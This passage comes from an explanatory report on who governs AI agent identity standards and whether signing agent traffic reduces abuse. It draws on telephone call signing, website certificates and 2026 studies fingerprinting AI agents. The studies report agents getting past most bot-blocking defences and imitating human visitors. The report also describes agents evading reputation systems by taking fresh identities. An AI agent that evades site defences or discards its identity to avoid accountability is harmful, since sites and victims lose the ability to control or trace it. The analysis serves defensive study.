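| How can others remove an abuser? | Appeals, and bans from mailing lists | A browser maker drops the issuer | ICANN can end a contract; its community can remove directors | The owners would have to act against one of their own | The Platinum members would have to act against one of their own |

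### The bodies now handling agent identity

Web Bot Auth has the IETF's protections. The booking agency can object to a change, and the chairs must address the substance of its objection. Cloudflare and Google, which employ Meunier and Major, both have a commercial interest in the result, but neither can publish the standard alone.

Web Bot Auth's narrow scope limits what those protections cover. Flanagan (2026) explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that a neighbouring IETF group lets publishers express preferences about how AI systems use their content, but leaves authenticating crawlers to Web Bot Auth. Web Bot Auth lets websites decide which authenticated agents to admit. If Cloudflare unfairly dropped the agency from its list, the agency could not appeal to the IETF.

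The Agent Name Service belongs to a legal entity that the Linux Foundation uses for its projects, and a Technical Steering Committee guides the specification and settles disputes that lower-level teams can't resolve. This is an improvement on control by GoDaddy alone, but it doesn't by itself protect small operators. If most committee members work for companies that sell domains and registrations, they could vote for rules that require more of both. Who employs the committee's members will therefore matter more than the Linux Foundation's involvement.

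The Registration Authorities also need a check on their power, because they can revoke an agent's registration, and a complaint to the steering committee about the specification would not restore it. Competing authorities would help an agent only if it could move its registration and history from one to another.

DNSid currently has the least protection. It is a draft written solely by Ihsanullah, an employee of Identity Digital. Anyone can comment on it, and the IETF's patent rule applies, but until a working group adopts the draft, he can decide what the next version says and nobody can overrule him.

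In early 2021, less than a year after ICANN stopped it from buying .org, the investment firm Ethos Capital agreed to buy a controlling stake in Donuts, a company that runs many domain endings. Donuts renamed itself Identity Digital in 2022. *Vint Cerf joins Identity Digital Innovation Labs as an Advisor* (2026), published on Ethos Capital's website, describes the division's purpose as building an accountability anchor for AI agents.

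This doesn't show that DNSid is a bad design or that anyone intends to misuse it. The agency could use DNSid with a domain that Identity Digital doesn't run. But ICANN's contracts set no price limit for most newer domain endings, including Identity Digital's, so an operator that builds its agents' histories on one of them could face higher fees later.

| Question | Web Bot Auth | Agent Name Service | DNSid |
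|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part? | Anyone | Anyone can contribute | Anyone can comment |
| Who decides? | Chairs, by rough consensus, then the IETF's leaders | The steering committee and the teams under it | Ihsanullah, for now |
| Who holds patents and names? | The IETF's disclosure rule applies | The Linux Foundation's project entity sets the trademark policy | The IETF's disclosure rule applies |
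| Who runs the registry? | Cloudflare and others keep separate lists | Registration Authorities | Domain registries, including Identity Digital |
| Who pays? | Mainly participants' employers | Mainly companies that support the project | Identity Digital |
| How can others remove an abuser? | Appeals cover the standard but not the lists | The committee can settle disputes within the project | Relying parties can only stop using the design |

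A simple remedy for DNSid would be to give the draft to a working group before many operators depend on it. Ethos could then sell Identity Digital, or Identity Digital could change its plans, without giving anyone control over the next version.

### The auditing proposal at the IETF

The IETF's treatment of Kühlewind and Birkholz's auditing proposal shows how a standards body can keep participation open while strictly limiting what gets discussed. In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), they sent a draft charter to an open mailing list on 20 May and asked for comments by that Friday. They wanted a "Birds of a Feather" session, a meeting at which participants discuss a possible new subject. Wood (2026), in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, explains that a session meant to lead to a working group has to show enough consensus and energy, and a tight enough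 scope.

Anyone may request such a session, but the IETF's leaders decide which requests to accept. The IETF's *BOF Requests* page listed four other proposals, including a plan for a global agent registry. On 6 July, less than two weeks before the Vienna meeting, the IETF marked Kühlewind's request as declined and gave no reason in the public record. She had previously chaired the Internet Architecture Board, so connections inside the organization evidently did not guarantee acceptance.

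The refusal isn't evidence that a company blocked the proposal. The meeting had other sessions on AI agents, and the draft was only weeks old. But an unexplained refusal is hard to distinguish from an unfair one, and the IETF could easily have published a short explanation.

The proposal got its session in San Francisco in November. The IETF agenda allotted 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of specific solutions. Jonathan Rosenberg was to speak about ordinary users, Warren Kumari about companies that buy cloud services, and Nick Steele about auditing speech and text. The organisers planned to end with questions to the room and next steps.

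By early December, the IETF had not decided to form a working group. The proposal was initially refused and is now under public discussion, but the IETF has not yet agreed to write an auditing standard.

Forming a working group takes time even after a successful session. At a July session on how agents find each other, Éric Vyncke, one of the IETF's leaders, outlined a timetable, according to the minutes. If participants could settle the charter by September, the leaders could discuss it in October and the group could be ready for November. If the disagreements continued, he warned, it might still not be ready in March. Writing the standard would begin only once the group was formed, although engineers could keep improving their drafts in the meantime.

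### Replaceable registries and funders without votes

The clearest common feature of the better-protected systems is that whoever runs the registry or issues the credentials can be replaced without users losing their names. The IETF can appoint a new registry keeper. ICANN moved .org from the company VeriSign to Public Interest Registry in 2003, and charities kept their addresses. DigiNotar's customers could get certificates for the same domains from other issuers. By contrast, a card network owns its root keys, and a bank it expels can't transfer its membership elsewhere.

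Outside evidence also helped, but only when someone had the power and a reason to act on it. Ayer could find bad certificates in the logs, and browser makers could then expel Symantec. Charities' complaints about the sale of .org would have achieved much less if ICANN had had no right to refuse it. For agents, this would mean letting operators and sites see why a registry removed an entry and giving an independent body the power to restore it.

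Separating funding from votes also looks useful, though funding alone doesn't predict how a body will behave. The IETF's sponsors don't get votes, while the companies that pay the most at EMVCo and the Agentic AI Foundation hold most of the power. Browser makers pay for their own lists of trusted certificate issuers and decide who is on them, yet they have removed some very bad issuers.

Five cases can't establish which of these features caused neutrality. Even if each of the six tests had only a yes or no answer, there would be 64 possible combinations (2⁶), and the cases cover at most five. Like the famous protocol contests, they leave out the early failures. The Agentic AI Foundation is barely a year old, too new to be an example of lasting neutrality. The IETF may have stayed fairly neutral because large network companies needed to connect to each other, regardless of its rules.

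These cases give stronger evidence about which safeguards are insufficient than about which ones work. The Internet Society agreed to sell .org despite being a non-profit, ICANN removed the price limits despite consulting the public, and DigiNotar failed despite being audited. An agent registry could rely less on such safeguards by publishing a record of its removals, letting operators transfer their entries, and requiring an independent body's consent before any sale.

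## Whether identifying the sender reduces abuse

A neutral registry of AI agents would be of little use unless knowing who sent an agent reduces the harm that agents do. Supporters of open protocols, company lists and public registries all assume this. The closest test comes from the United States, where telephone companies have had to sign calls since 2021.

### Signed telephone calls

Telephone scammers often make a false number appear on the screen of the person they call, such as the number of that person's bank. The American signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, is meant to prevent this. An IETF working group wrote the underlying protocols, and industry bodies specified how telephone companies should use them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates those companies, explains the process in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules:

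1. The caller's telephone company writes a short statement containing its own name, the calling number and a letter from A to C.
2. It signs the statement and sends it with the call, along with the location of its public key.
3. Each company that carries the call passes the statement on.
4. The recipient's company checks the signature, and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

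An A means the company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. A C means it can vouch for neither, usually because the call came from another company, perhaps abroad.

Callers don't sign anything. The letter records what a telephone company claims to know about a paying customer, so the company has a reason to overstate what it knows. A company that hosts AI agents and vouches for its customers would have the same conflict of interest.

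Congress called for "the speedy implementation" of caller authentication in the 2019 TRACED Act (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). Large phone companies had to start signing calls by the end of June 2021. Most small ones had until June 2022 or June 2023, and the FCC gave the earlier date to those without their own network facilities because it found them a likely source of illegal calls. The requirement covers only internet-based networks because older equipment can't carry the signatures.

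#### How many calls and robocalls carry a signature

More than five years after the duty began, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). That was the highest share yet recorded by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software and collects its figures from hundreds of telephone companies. The call-analysis company TNS (2025) found a much higher share, 84%, for calls between the biggest American carriers in the first half of 2025. Older equipment seems to be a major cause of the gap. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* counts eight submissions to an FCC review that included complaints about such equipment.

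TransNexus' August figures also allow a rough estimate of how many robocalls are signed, assuming the company's overall robocall rate of 3.2% includes unsigned calls. Robocalls are automated calls, and some are legal, such as appointment reminders.

| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls at this level | Robocalls per 1,000 calls of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 5.4 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 2.2 |
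| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 6.2 |
| Unsigned, or signed with no level reported | 52.5% | About 3.5% | 18.2 |
| All calls | 100% | 3.2% | 32.0 |

On this estimate, at least 43% of robocalls were signed (13.8 of every 32), not far below the 54.8% for all calls. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a call is a robocall. An A is stronger evidence, because robocalls are half as common among A calls as among all calls.

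But the ten signing companies with the highest proportion of robocalls also gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. The technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a right to use a number, and Lingo Telecom accepted a general promise from its customers. In January 2024 it gave As and valid signatures to calls that displayed a false number and used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

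#### What happened to complaints

Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, fell from more than 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to about 1.1 million in 2024. This is the best evidence in favour of signing, because the decline began soon after signing became mandatory.

The number of robocalls didn't fall similarly. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) counted 44.5 billion in the first ten months of 2025, slightly more than in the same period of 2024. That count includes legal calls, so scam calls could have fallen even though the total didn't. People may also complain less because their phones now block or label more calls. Signatures help identify which calls to block or label, but so do other methods, such as detecting numbers that suddenly make thousands of short calls.

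In July 2022 the FCC ordered telephone companies to stop carrying calls from a huge car-warranty scam. The order probably mattered a great deal, since such calls had nearly disappeared by the end of the year. The staggered deadlines for signing calls don't easily separate the effect of signing from that of enforcement. The small companies that had to start early were the ones the FCC already suspected, so a simple comparison between them and the others would be misleading.

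#### Known offenders stayed connected

The companies carrying illegal calls are fairly easy to find. The FCC, whose database lists more than 10,000 telephone companies, cites an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined. Consumer advocates told the regulator that investigators had repeatedly traced scam calls to one provider, SK Teleco, and that the companies carrying its traffic kept doing so after investigators told them.

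Telephone companies had little financial reason to stop carrying calls from known offenders, because they earn money from the calls they carry. The FCC now proposes to make each company investigate the companies whose calls it accepts and act on what it finds. Under such a rule, a company that ignored a known offender would risk a penalty, which a signature alone can't impose.

### Certificates and honest websites

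Website certificates are much more widely used than signed calls. They protect people from eavesdroppers and from impostors who don't control a site's domain, but they don't show whether the site's owner is honest. The security company PhishLabs found that about 84% of phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords, used certificates at the end of 2020. Most of these certificates were accurate, because the fraudster did control the domain.

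Some certificates also include a company's legal name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll set up a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, like the payments company, and obtained a certificate for it. Browsers then displayed the name beside his site's address. Carroll had told the truth about his company, but a visitor could easily have mistaken it for the payments company.

The padlock that browsers displayed for encrypted sites misled people too. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood exactly what it meant, and Chrome replaced it in 2023, partly because people thought it meant a site was trustworthy. A "verified agent" badge could cause the same confusion, since under Web Bot Auth it might mean only that the agent's operator controls a web address.

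### How little agent traffic is signed

Nobody can yet measure how signatures affect abuse by agents, because so few agents sign their requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some of Google's agents use the protocol, and that those don't sign every request. Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well as signatures.

Meta started signing its agent's requests later. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome noticed signatures on some of Muse's requests from about 12 October, though Meta had not announced the change. Jérôme Segura of DataDome called the number of signed requests "relatively small" but growing, and gave no percentage.

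OpenAI's ChatGPT agent also signs its requests, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). The overall share of signed requests could rise quickly, since Meta and OpenAI send most of the agent requests in HUMAN Security's figures. The best indication of the current share is Arkose's finding that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity. That figure covers other methods of identification as well as Web Bot Auth, so probably no more than 2.3% of those sessions were signed.

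### Recognising agents that don't sign

Three studies from 2026 tried to recognise agents by the technical traces they leave, whether or not they identify themselves. The traces include how an agent's software sets up a connection, the features of its browser, and how it types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven agents and 56 students use a test website to book flights, shop and post in a forum. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used pages designed to bring out differences in behaviour, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, studied only technical traces, not behaviour, and tested how well common defences kept agents out.

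| Study | Agents tested | Setting | Result | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Comet | One test site with three tasks | A perfect score using all traces | The program knows only the seven agents it was trained on |
| Kang and colleagues | Six, including agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | One test site with five kinds of page | 100% accuracy, but a score only a little above 0.6 after three requests | The content of a page affects how agents behave on it |
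| Fayolle and colleagues | Six, some in the cloud and some on local computers | Nine test sites with different defences, January to May 2026 | All six distinguishable from people and from each other | The researchers' own computers stood in for human visitors |

The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed agents and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best score. A shop may not be able to rely on the method, despite its near-perfect scores on a test site. When Wang and colleagues trained their program on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell from nearly 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser features raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. A real shop would also get visits from agents that the program had never seen.

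False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the scores. Packer found that agents made up 0.2% of visitors, or 200 in every 100,000. If a program caught all 200 but mistook 1% of people for agents, it would also flag 998 people, about five for each agent. The study by Wang and colleagues was too small to rule out an error rate that high. Its final test included only about 109 human visits, and even a perfect result on so few is compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. The volunteers were all undergraduates, and people who use accessibility software or let a password manager fill in forms might look more like agents than they did.

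Existing defences did worse. Some agents got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tested, although trying to look human often made an agent easier to spot. When Wang and colleagues enabled Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because it had identified itself, as Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot. A site that relies on such tools may therefore block agents that identify themselves and admit others that don't.

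These methods will probably get less reliable as agents change, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race. Even a perfect method would recognise only the software, so a shop could use the traces to slow an agent down or ask for a signature, but it wouldn't know whom to bill.

### Agents with no lasting name

Signing every message wouldn't identify every sender. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority over them. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it runs, but an agent on somebody's own computer has no comparable issuer. The platform has no commercial reason to vouch for agents it doesn't control, and nobody can make the owner of a self-hosted agent join an identity scheme.

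Reid and colleagues point out that an agent without a lasting identity can cheat one counterparty and then deal with the next as a different agent. It can also pose as many agents at once and praise itself in a reputation system. They cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each.

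A self-hosted agent can still sign what it sends, since anyone can publish a key at a web address. But losing that address may cost its owner very little. If a domain costs $10 and a scam earns $200 before sites block it, the scammer can buy a new domain each time and keep $190. Blocking the domain deters the scammer only if a new one costs more than the scam earns, or if newcomers can't do much damage. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when people can easily get new names, communities have to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones.

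Reid and colleagues think agents need something like Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues free website certificates automatically and helped make encryption almost universal. This would widen coverage, because a hobbyist could get a credential as easily as a large company. But giving free credentials to anyone who asked would also make it easier for abusers to return under a new name. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified person and allowing only one basic credential per person. Verifying millions of people is expensive, and it brings back the privacy risks that critics of identification fear.

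### Deterring, tracing and stopping

Identification could reduce harm by discouraging people from causing it, helping victims find out who was responsible, or letting someone stop an agent that is still running. An open protocol would help with these to different degrees.

#### Deterrence

Deterrence depends on the chance of being identified, the chance of then being punished, and the size of the penalty. Suppose a scam earns $1,000, investigators identify 5% of scammers, and a court or company punishes a fifth of those. Only 1% of scammers are punished, so the penalty would have to exceed $100,000 to make the scam unprofitable on average. If investigators identified half of all scammers, a penalty of just over $10,000 would be enough.

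An open protocol can do little to produce that improvement, because scammers don't have to sign. Telephone companies kept carrying SK Teleco's calls, which shows that action can remain unlikely even when the offender is known. Laws and contracts matter more here than who owns the protocol.

#### Tracing after harm

Shared formats help most with tracing. American telephone companies trace a suspicious call by asking each company in turn where it got the call, and a signature can help investigators find the company that put the call on the network. Investigators traced the false Biden calls through Lingo Telecom to a company in Texas, but the political consultant who had ordered them became known only after the man who made the recording spoke to journalists. The FCC fined the consultant $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

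The signature and the companies' records led to an operator, but it took a witness to find the operator's customer. Agents could be easier to trace if each company recorded the delegation chain in a format the others could read. Making that format public would make the records easier to use in small disputes like the traveller's. The format doesn't strictly need a neutral owner, since an industry-run authority sets the rules for signing phone calls in the United States.

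#### Cutting off a running agent

Stopping an agent requires control over something it needs, such as an account, a server or a place on a list, and depends least on openness. In two telephone cases, an authority had the power to refuse access. The FCC voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to American telephone numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026). The industry authority that decides who may sign calls removed many companies in 2025 after FCC orders (STI-GA, *2025 STIGA Public Report*, 2026).

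A platform can shut down an agent on its own servers within seconds, whether the protocol is open or closed. An open format would mainly help shops warn each other about it. But if the agent and its model both run on the owner's computer, shops can refuse the agent, but perhaps only the owner can turn it off. The agent's internet provider or bank could still make it less useful.

### A trial that would settle the question

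The evidence from telephone calls and websites can't show what would happen with agents, but a company that filters traffic for many shops could find out. It could recruit 3,000 online shops and assign them at random to three groups for a year:

1. Any agent may place an order, within limits on speed and spending.
2. An agent must sign its order, but any web address will do.
3. An agent must sign its order with a key linked to an operator whose legal identity somebody has checked.

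All three groups would use the same tools to recognise agents that don't declare themselves. The researchers would count fraudulent orders from every visitor, including those who seem to be people. Otherwise, if a fraudster stopped using a declared agent and imitated a person, the study would wrongly record a drop in fraud. The researchers would also measure how many honest customers were turned away, how much money victims recovered, and how often blocked operators came back, as far as payment details and delivery addresses could show.

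Fraudsters might move to shops with weaker rules. To detect this, the researchers could apply the signing rules to most shops in some product categories and to only a few in others. If shops without a signing rule had more fraud in the categories where most shops had one, some of the fraud would have moved.

Suppose the first group had 10 fraudulent orders per 10,000, the second had 9.8 and the third had 5, with no sign that fraud had moved elsewhere. That would mean knowing the legal operator reduces abuse and a signature alone does almost nothing. If all three groups stayed near 10, identification could still be worthwhile, provided victims in the third group recovered more of their money than those in the other two. Otherwise, shops would do better to spend their money on limits and refunds.
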